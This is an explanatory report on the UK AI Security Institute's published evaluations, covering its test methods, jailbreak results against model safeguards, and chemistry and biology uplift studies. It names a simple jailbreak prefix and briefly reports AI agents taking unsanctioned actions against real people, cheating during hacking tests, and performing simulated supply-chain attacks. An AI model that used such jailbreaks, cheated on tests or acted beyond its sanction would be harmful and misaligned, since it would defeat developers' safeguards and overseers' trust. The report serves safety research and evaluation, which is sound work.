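# What the UK AI Security Institute Has Found: Its Main Published Results and How They Were Used

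## The institute, its tests and its publications

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their protections against misuse. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, by AISI's count, has more than 100 technical staff. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It took its current name on 14 February 2025.

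The institute's mission, according to the UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government had little AI expertise at first. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that the department employed one AI researcher in June 2023 and that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

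AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. At Bletchley the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety testing, and AISI's access to unreleased models depends on such agreements. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI's first statement of method, described the institute as "not a regulator" and left decisions about release to the companies. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, reported that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. In September 2025 AISI still described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations".

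The access companies give AISI affects what it can measure. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, asked companies for a version of each model without the training to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other protections, and access to fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen tasks. Fourteen months later, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute often had no fine-tuning access.

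### The kinds of test

Nearly everything AISI tests is a large language model (usually shortened to "model"), a program trained on huge quantities of text that replies to the text or, in many cases, images a user gives it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Testers usually set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, and therefore how much computing it can use.

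The quickest test is a question set. Testers ask a model hundreds of questions, mostly open-ended ones that call for answers of 100 to 400 words, such as how to write code for a laboratory robot. Experts could not mark all the answers in the time available, so AISI uses an automated grader, a language model that marks other models' answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe the grading process in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. The grader reads the question, the answer and specialists' marking guidance, reasons through them, and returns one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect, or no answer. The model being tested answers each question several times, typically five, and AISI averages the grades. When a new system is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family of models, human experts also mark about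 50 of its answers to check that the grader's marks still match theirs.

A raw score is hard to interpret alone, so AISI usually compares it with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions or tasks. The specialists who set the baseline for AISI's chemistry and biology questions in May 2024 had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web, and took up to an hour over each question. The baseline depends on who takes the test and under what conditions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that experts with plenty of time and web access come close to an upper limit of human ability, while novices in a hurry are more like the average user working without AI. Pay also affects the baseline. When participants could earn a bonus for each correct answer, some typed a brief wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on.

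AISI devised long written tasks to test whether a model could guide someone through a piece of work, since short answers show only what it knows. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) gives an example in which the model must write full instructions for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide while keeping the new gene from spreading to other plants. An automated grader works up a scale from 0 to 10 and stops at the first level whose requirements the plan fails to meet. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would not work. A human expert would need several hours to write a perfect plan. The marking can be unreliable, because a sound method earns a low score if the specialists left it out of their guidance, and human experts who re-marked a sample of passing plans were often stricter than the grader. Writing a plan also involves no trial and error, which is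 where much laboratory work goes wrong.

In an agent task, the model has to do the work itself, using a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it act in steps. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe this process in the technical report on their joint test of OpenAI's model o1. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model replies with a command, which the scaffold runs on an isolated virtual machine, adding the output to the record. This repeats until the model finishes or uses up its allowance. The task might be to repair a fault on a Linux computer. Hacking tests often use capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises that are simple to mark because the model solves them by finding a hidden piece of text. An agent score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a better scaffold can raise the score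 without any change to the model.

A cyber range is a larger agent task. Experts build a simulated computer network with its own machines, services and weaknesses, and the model has to attack it through a long sequence of steps. The model starts with a foothold inside the network. One of the ranges in the *Trends Report* had nine flags, each marking a stage of the attack. As of July 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a completed attack is weaker evidence that the model could successfully attack a well-defended company than a poorly defended one.

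The remaining tests need people. In red-teaming, testers act as a system's attackers. They often target a model's safeguards, the measures its developer uses to stop it from helping with harmful requests. To get past these, they look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer anyway. One simple jailbreak tells the model to begin its reply with words like "Sure, I'm happy to help". AISI also uses "red-teaming" for work in which experts probe what a model can do, either step by step through a set scenario or from a broad goal such as making a lot of money. This probing goes deeper than a question set, but it takes so much expert time that AISI usually tries each scenario only once.

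An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without access to a model. In one AISI study, people without specialist training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and the others with only the internet. Pencharz and colleagues call this design the gold standard for measuring how helpful a model is, since it tests the help directly instead of inferring it from the model's answers. Such studies are slow and expensive, with tasks that can last weeks, and AISI must choose tasks that are informative about misuse without being dangerous themselves.

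AISI uses randomised trials to measure how conversations with a model affect users. In its persuasion experiments, participants gave their view on a political issue before and after discussing it with a model, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group. Because participants were assigned at random, the researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the model, at least for the people and conversations in the study. AISI uses surveys to study what people do outside experiments. For example, it has asked UK voters whether they used a chatbot to look into election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. Surveys can estimate how common a habit is if people remember and report it accurately, but they cannot establish its effects.

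These methods require very different amounts of time and effort, and in October 2024 AISI described a plan for combining them. Automated tests would come first and take a few days. If they showed a relevant jump in ability, staff would spend one or two weeks adjusting prompts and tools by hand, devising new attacks and bringing in some expert red-teaming. Only a large jump or a worrying finding would lead to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. AISI called this its "ideal end state" and said that nobody yet knew how well the quicker tests predict the results of the more intensive ones.

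### How AISI publishes

Under the February 2024 statement of approach, AISI would publish a "select portion" of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive and national-security material. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests.

The institute published its first technical post in May 2024. It covered five models already in public use, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Each developer privately received the detailed findings on its own model. The institute's first report on a named model, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, came out that November and was produced jointly with its American counterpart, US AISI. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model in October. The public report appeared four weeks after the release, without the biology results that UK AISI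 chose to withhold. The two institutes' joint report on o1 came out in December.

The published results covered a small part of AISI's work. According to Ilott and Leung, AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year, but its main public results at the time concerned the five anonymous ones. Until the end of 2025, most results went only to government and the companies concerned.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) called the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of 18 December 2025 the institute's "first public overview" of how the most advanced systems were changing. The report drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. AISI pooled the results and left out the names of models and companies, so readers can follow the best score in each field over time but cannot tell whose model achieved it.

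In 2026 AISI began publishing frequent blog posts, many of which name the model tested. It published hacking evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and in July it published one of the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, the successor to the American institute. Other posts covered cheating during tests, a new way to attack safeguards, and an incident in which AI agents under test at AISI took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The posts on named models are mostly about hacking and unsanctioned behaviour. AISI has published less on chemistry and biology, so readers depend much more on the pooled figures in the *Trends Report* for those subjects.

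### What AISI says a result means

AISI has never presented its tests as safety certification. In the May 2024 post, it wrote that its work "does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'", so even a bad result does not prove that a model is unsafe. The joint report on o1 includes a similar disclaimer, on the grounds that the size and likelihood of a risk depend on many things besides what a model can do.

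A test may understate a model's ability because staff have limited time before a release, often cannot fine-tune the model, and do not always build the best scaffold or let the model use as much computing power as it could. In the o1 tests, the two institutes spent much less on each task than they would have paid a human to do it. A test may also overstate what a model would achieve in practice, where delays, costs and the difficulty of fitting it into existing systems limit its usefulness. The UK government's press release for the *Trends Report*, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

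Companies sometimes give AISI an early version of a model, or one with different safeguards from the public release. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested lacked some of the protections planned for release. It also had trouble using its tools, which staff had to work around.

### Main publications, February 2024 to October 2026

| Date | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2024 | *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* | Risks, methods and publication policy |
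| 20 May 2024 | *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update* | Tests of five unnamed public models |
| 24 October 2024 | *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* | How to design and run independent tests |
| 19 November 2024 | *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* | Joint UK-US tests of a named model |
| 3 December 2024 | *Long-Form Tasks* | Method for long written science tasks |
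| 18 December 2024 | *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* | Joint UK-US tests of a named model |
| 30 September 2025 | *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* | Survey and trials on political information |
| 4 December 2025 | *How do AI models persuade?* | Experiments on political persuasion |
| 18 December 2025 | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Pooled results from more than 30 models |
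| 17 February 2026 | *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* | Automated attacks on safeguards |
| 13 April 2026 | *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* | Hacking tests |
| 30 April 2026 | *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* | Hacking tests |
| 21 July 2026 | *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* | Rule-breaking by models during hacking tests |
| 28 September 2026 | *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* | Unsanctioned behaviour in simulations |
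| 23 October 2026 | *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* | Causes of the incident during AISI's own testing |

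## Attacks on model safeguards

AISI tests the layers of safeguards that developers put on their models by attacking them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they often run separate monitoring programs that block dangerous answers before the user sees them. Some also try to detect and ban malicious users, or offer bounties to people who report ways round the safeguards.

### The May 2024 test

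AISI's May 2024 post covers five anonymous models but gives safeguards results for only four: Red, Purple, Blue and Green. It gives none for Yellow, so reports that AISI jailbroke all five go beyond the evidence it published. The mistake is easy to make because the post's summary describes "all tested LLMs" (large language models) as vulnerable.

The testers used two sets of harmful questions. One was HarmBench, a public benchmark. AISI wrote the other and limited it to questions about information that people with a legitimate purpose would be unlikely to need, so that refusing was nearly always the right response.

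AISI's testers first put the questions to each model directly, without trying to get round its safeguards. They then used a different attack on each model. AISI called these attacks relatively basic, and they needed only the standard access that developers offer to outside programmers. The testers tuned each attack on a small set of questions and measured it on others they had held back, because a high score on the first set might have meant only that they had found a trick for those particular questions.

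An automated grader, backed up by human experts, judged whether the model had complied. AISI scored the first answer and also the most compliant of five answers to the same question. The five-answer score is relevant to an attacker who keeps asking, although that attacker must also recognise which of the answers is good.

Without an attack, most of the models complied with relatively few of the harmful questions. The highest compliance rate was 28%, for the Green model on AISI's private set. With an attack, all four models complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question.

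A jailbroken model might agree to help but give a useless answer. AISI could not check for this directly because neither set of harmful questions came with correct answers that it could report. Instead, it gave the models a third set, of harmless questions on subjects similar to those in the private set, and compared their accuracy with and without the attack. Accuracy did not fall substantially, so the answers to the harmful questions were probably as good as the models could manage. However, a model may know less about dangerous material than about related harmless science.

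AISI concluded that the models were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". This fell just short of a finding of universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on one model across a range of malicious requests, and the 2024 attacks did so when AISI allowed five attempts. But AISI later added that a strong universal jailbreak must also extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it, and in 2024 it had measured accuracy only on harmless questions. It had also tested each question separately, while a harmful project usually takes many exchanges. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of AISI's jailbreaking team, defined universal jailbreaks as ones that let a user carry out a harmful process over many interactions with the model.

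### A universal jailbreak for every system

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not state how many systems that was, and AISI did not run every kind of test on all of the more than 30 models it had evaluated.

AISI measures how long it takes to jailbreak a model, as well as whether it can be done. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on their safeguards against biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, which AISI reported as a 40-fold increase in time. The two attacks worked about equally well once the expert had found them. AISI expected that a novice would need far longer to develop one like the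 second.

AISI used this comparison to support its headline that safeguards are improving, and Davies said that seven hours would have been very welcome news six months earlier. Two models are enough to show that a large improvement is possible, but not to establish a rate of improvement or to show that the typical model has become harder to attack. AISI did not disclose whether one company made both models, so part of the difference may come from who built them rather than six months of progress. Each figure also comes from a single successful search, and another expert might have been quicker or slower.

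The seven hours may instead understate how much stronger the second model's safeguards were. According to Davies, AISI's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time the defences have improved, so they may have been more skilled by the time they reached the second model. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

Attack time also measures only how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Anyone who gets the jailbreak afterwards can use it without repeating the seven hours of work, until the developer blocks it.

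### Uneven protection

A model can be much harder to jailbreak for some purposes than for others. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Some monitoring programs check for only one kind of misuse, so weaker defences cover the rest. AISI also suggested that subjects with few innocent uses are easier to safeguard because developers can block more requests about them without hindering ordinary users. Even within one kind of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

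This unevenness helps explain why public evidence on jailbreaks is contradictory. A company can accurately report strong protection against biological misuse even as people on social media post toxic output from the same model soon after its release.

Safeguards also vary widely between developers. Davies reported that some recent models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak for biological misuse and others about five hours. AISI attributed such differences mainly to how much effort a company had put into building and testing its defences, and to which of its products it had chosen to protect. This tenfold difference between models of roughly the same age is another reason not to read the 40-fold figure as a measure of progress over time.

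Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, are the hardest to protect. Users can easily undo the training that makes the model refuse, and they can switch off any monitoring. The developer cannot fix a weakness in copies that other people already hold. In its tests, AISI broke the safeguards on these models about as quickly as those on the less well-defended closed models.

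One possible remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI described early evidence for this method in the *Trends Report*, but was unsure how precise or effective it would be in practice. In October 2026 AISI published an assessment of the method in open-weight models of proteins. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training might undo it. That is a serious limitation for an open-weight model, since anyone with the skill and computing power can train it further.

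### Capability and robustness

AISI has not seen strong evidence that models become harder to jailbreak as they become more intelligent. Some people expected this when Davies first worked on jailbreaks, because a clever enough model would recognise what an attacker was doing. AISI selected attacks from a public competition, run with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked models in a variety of situations. It measured the attacks' average success rate against each model and compared that rate with the model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

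The relationship between capability and robustness was weak. In a linear fit, differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). The trend was slightly positive, according to Davies, but tiny compared with the 40-fold difference between the two models in the biological misuse tests. Davies attributed the large gains to targeted investment, such as separate programs that flag harmful conversations.

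The comparison is between existing models whose developers had spent very different amounts on defence, so it cannot rule out that greater capability would help if everything else were equal. Davies also called GPQA a flawed measure of capability. Still, the result is good evidence against assuming that a more capable model will be safer from misuse without extra work. AISI pointed out that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if its developer relies on a much weaker model to monitor it.

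More recent figures from OpenAI are consistent with this account. On the company's own jailbreak tests for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited new training techniques aimed at robustness, but Astra is also the more capable model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the techniques or the greater capability caused the improvement.

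### Results from 2026

In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Because a program can do part of the search, the hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak become a less reliable measure of security.

Much of the published safeguards testing in 2026 concerned hacking. In June, AISI tested the final launch version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported that the testers developed a jailbreak within a few hours that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days they had extended it to malicious tasks with several steps, but they did not get the model to complete a long one. AISI called these interim results from a compressed period of testing. It warned that the time taken to develop the jailbreaks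 did not measure how robust Fable 5 was relative to other models, partly because the team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the model's release, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and they appeared not to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

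OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its monitoring model, and immediate feedback on how its safeguards had classified each attempt. A real attacker would lack this help and would probably need much longer. These results also concern hacking, so the drop from seven hours in the earlier biological test to a few hours in 2026 does not show that safeguards got worse.

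*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured the cost of an attack instead of the time. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or hacking assistance. The costs varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The GPT-5.6 result is compatible with AISI's, since AISI had inside information and several rounds in which to use it. The comparison also supports AISI's finding that protection varies greatly between developers.

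The published results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, are better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to produce forbidden help while preserving the model's ability to do relevant tasks. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that yielded help with writing exploits, and the company added protections against them. The card's account of jailbreak testing does not mention AISI, so these results do not change AISI's record of breaking every system it has tested.

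### From compliance to danger

In making the 40-fold comparison, AISI cautioned that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The same caveat applies to the 2024 result.

A jailbreak can do serious harm only if the model's answers are accurate and give the attacker something that would otherwise be hard to get. The attacker must also understand the answers well enough to act on them, and will usually need the model's help through many steps. AISI's evidence is strongest on accuracy, since its universal jailbreaks extracted information nearly as accurate as an unprotected model would give. Experts carried out the attacks, so the tests provide much less evidence about what novices could do with the answers. Uplift studies are a better way to find that out.

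OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about isolated failures because attackers need sustained help. In its analysis of biological threats, OpenAI judged that an attacker would probably need repeated troubleshooting suited to the project, so frequent refusals would be a real obstacle. A serious hacking operation might take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Needing a new jailbreak for each one would greatly increase the attacker's effort and reduce the quality of the work, and a universal jailbreak removes most of that burden.

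OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 show why it matters how a jailbreak's success is measured. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely affected its ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model's success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI added further protections. A test that counted only whether the model agreed to help could have made the attack look far more useful than it was. However, these results cover only one attack, and AISI's testers found others that did support long tasks.

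In 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks used for hacking, which takes some of these differences into account. It scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find or obtain it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first gets the lowest overall rating, whatever its other scores.

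Anthropic illustrated the point with Log4Shell, a real software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. If the model complied in the same way today, its output would give an attacker nothing, because every scanner now detects the flaw. On this scale, a finding that a jailbreak is universal relates mainly to the second item, and the hours an expert needs to discover the jailbreak mainly to the fourth, but neither is enough to establish the first.

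Compliance still matters. A model that reliably refuses gives a malicious user no help, and an attacker with expertise can check and correct a flawed answer. A high compliance rate is best read as a sign that one barrier has failed, and how much that matters depends on what the model knows and who is asking.

### How imperfect safeguards buy time

Expert attackers can break the safeguards on every system AISI has tested. AISI's first argument for safeguards in the *Trends Report* is that they can still delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Safeguards on today's best models cannot keep such an ability from malicious users for ever, because the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly. Many more developers will later be able to produce abilities that only a few companies can produce today, and some will release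 them with weak safeguards or none.

AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the delay between when defenders know about or anticipate an AI ability and when malicious people can put it to practical use. During this delay, governments can strengthen their rules, and people can use the technology to prepare for attacks. On this view, a safeguard can be worthwhile even if someone eventually breaks it, provided that society uses the time.

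Safeguards on closed models can do little to delay misuse once an open-weight model has the same ability, so the gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long the delay might last. The *Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, based on outside data about general ability. For hacking, AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The delay that safeguards can provide therefore appears to be shrinking. A developer can lengthen it by holding a model back. Anthropic initially limited its Claude Mythos model to about 200 organisations, and, as SC Media reported, it predicted in June 2026 that other companies could release comparable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months.

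AISI's own findings suggest a weakness in the argument, because an attacker can skip the best-defended model and look for one of similar ability that takes 30 minutes to break. Strong safeguards at one or two companies therefore add little to the buffer if a close competitor neglects them. Determined attackers may also get through sooner than others. Etay Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, told SC Media that safeguards were "speed bumps rather than barricades", which slow people down but are unlikely to stop those with the most time and resources. The argument is strongest for people with little skill or patience, who would need far longer than AISI's experts to develop a new jailbreak.

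Safeguards can also slow down the defenders who are supposed to benefit from the extra time. Security staff often write a small working attack to check whether a flaw in their own software is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard protections and 92% in a version for vetted defenders. How much the extra time helps computer security therefore depends partly on how quickly companies can identify legitimate defenders and give them fuller access.

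## Chemistry and biology tests

AISI has used several methods to test how much models could help someone do dangerous work in chemistry or biology. These range from question sets, the least like real laboratory work, to studies of people working with models.

### Question sets

In May 2024 AISI asked the five anonymous models more than 600 questions about textbook biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and automating biology with laboratory robots. It kept the questions private. Some were phrased as a novice might ask them and contained a misconception that the model had to notice. Others were phrased as a specialist might ask them, and used jargon or dealt with a niche subject.

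Most of the models did about as well as the human experts, even though the experts could search the web. The Green model did slightly worse, and the Yellow model gave more partial answers than the experts did. The Purple model beat the experts at suggesting experiments in advanced biology. When AISI asked for code to run laboratory robots, models sometimes used functions that did not exist. The comparison with humans was limited because only two experts answered each textbook question and three answered each question on chemistry or automation.

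Less than 1% of the time, the automated grader accepted as correct an answer that human graders had marked incorrect, but it was much less reliable on partly correct answers. AISI measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.52 between the automated grader and humans, and 0.8 between humans. The Yellow model's shortfall was in the partial grades, so it is less certain than it looks. AISI improved the grader after this test. In September 2024 Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reported agreement of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets, but they used Krippendorff's alpha, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

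By December 2025 AISI was using two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for chemistry and one for biology. They covered experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI, models first passed the expert score in biology in the first quarter of 2024 and in chemistry in the third quarter.

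The *Trends Report* found that the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts in relative terms. The best biology score was about 1.6 times the experts' 38%, which works out to about 61%. That is a lead of about 23 percentage points, though the best model still missed nearly two-fifths of the marks. The models of 2022 scored roughly 0.6 times the expert baseline, which works out to about 23%.

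The expert baseline also calls for some caution, because AISI made the questions difficult on purpose and the experts included people without a doctorate in the subject. Some were professionals with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know less about laboratory technique than working scientists. AISI cautioned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

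### Plans, troubleshooting and DNA design

In three of its long written tasks, covering bacteriology, virology and chemistry, AISI asked models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments. A model can write a protocol in seconds. The first models to write feasible protocols, meaning ones that scored at least 5 out of 10, appeared in late 2024.

AISI then checked selected protocols in a laboratory and reported that they were feasible. This is better evidence than a grader's mark, because a plan can look complete on paper and still fail. But AISI did not publish how many protocols it tried or how many failed, so the check shows that some of the plans work but not what proportion do.

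The proportion matters because the automated marks could be generous. In Pencharz and colleagues' petunia task, the grader judged feasible 86% of the plans by OpenAI's o1-preview and 61% of those by the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two human experts re-marked a small sample of plans that had passed and downgraded more than 70% of them, often because a plan described one component in general terms when the marking guidance required its name. The experts followed the guidance strictly, so a lower mark doesn't prove that a plan would have failed, but the downgrades make the grader's percentages a poor estimate of how many plans would have worked.

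Experiments often go wrong, and a novice who cannot find the fault is stuck, however good the plan was. AISI therefore scored troubleshooting questions separately from the rest of its biology and chemistry question sets. Experts got 44% of them right in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by December 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could do so. The best model's biology score was almost 90% higher than the experts', or a little under 84%. But these were written questions that described the problem for the model, whereas a novice in a real laboratory has to notice what is relevant and describe it.

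Images can partly make up for a poor description. AISI also wrote questions that combined pictures with text, based on problems a novice would meet when following a protocol. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. Models gave much worse advice than a PhD student until mid-2025, when AISI first saw them outperform the experts.

Models did less well at designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The design is done on a computer before any laboratory work. AISI gave the models web search and biology software. The easier version of the test told them where in a database to find each DNA sequence, while the harder version left them to work out which sequences they needed. Models became able to retrieve the sequences even in the harder version, but they still struggled to produce a whole design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.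 AISI suggested that AI help might cut the work from weeks to days, though presumably only for a user who could spot and correct such errors.

### What non-experts can write

A model that scores well by itself may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. AISI's clearest published evidence on whether models help non-experts comes from its uplift study on virus recovery. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

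Odds, unlike probability, are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20 in every 100 people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, and dividing that by 2.175 gives a probability of 54%. In this example, odds that are 4.7 times higher make people 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

The difference between the two ratios depends on how common success was to begin with, as these invented starting rates show:

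| Success with the internet alone | Success after multiplying the odds by 4.7 | Times as likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The *Trends Report* does not give the two groups' success rates, so readers cannot calculate how much the probability of success changed. But the AI news publication Transformer, in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, reported that models made success "almost five times more likely". That figure would be about right only if hardly anyone in the internet group had succeeded.

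### Novices in the laboratory

The 4.7 figure concerns what people wrote, and AISI has published two sentences on what they could do in the laboratory. It reported that, in its internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI did not give the number of participants, the success rates or any results for a control group. It said it hoped to release more, but it had not published a fuller account on its blog by 26 October 2026. The link between use and success is weak evidence that the model was responsible, because more motivated or more able people may both ask more questions and do better work.

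A much better documented trial found little effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual monitoring programs. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models.

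The participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, working alone on five tasks. Together these modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Their main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each sample came from.

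Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. People with models succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Those with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, which was a statistically significant difference.

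The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but only nine people in total succeeded. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They later pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

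This is compatible with AISI's figure of 4.7, because AISI's participants had to write a feasible plan, while those in the trial had to carry one out. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. Some early steps, such as choosing an approach and identifying materials, are close to what a written protocol requires, so AISI's result suggests that models would help with them.

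The later stages depended more on things the models conveyed badly or got wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach manual technique better than text. In the DNA assembly task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, which agrees with AISI's finding that models struggled to complete plasmid designs. A novice may also fail to recognise a wrong answer that an expert would reject.

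AISI's unpublished studies also fit, as far as their results are known. AISI says novices with a model "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks, and in Hong and colleagues' trial more than two-thirds of novices with a model grew cells. But more than half of the control group did so without one, so AISI's statement doesn't show how much the models contributed. The two sources differ on heavier use. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Different tasks, models or participants could explain this difference, as could chance.

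The trial may underestimate how much models can now help novices. Participants mostly used models released by mid-2025, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, even though AISI's tests suggest that models gave good advice based on images by then. But the trial was in some ways easier than a real project, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials, or combine the separate tasks into one continuous piece of work.

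### Rebuilding biological AI tools

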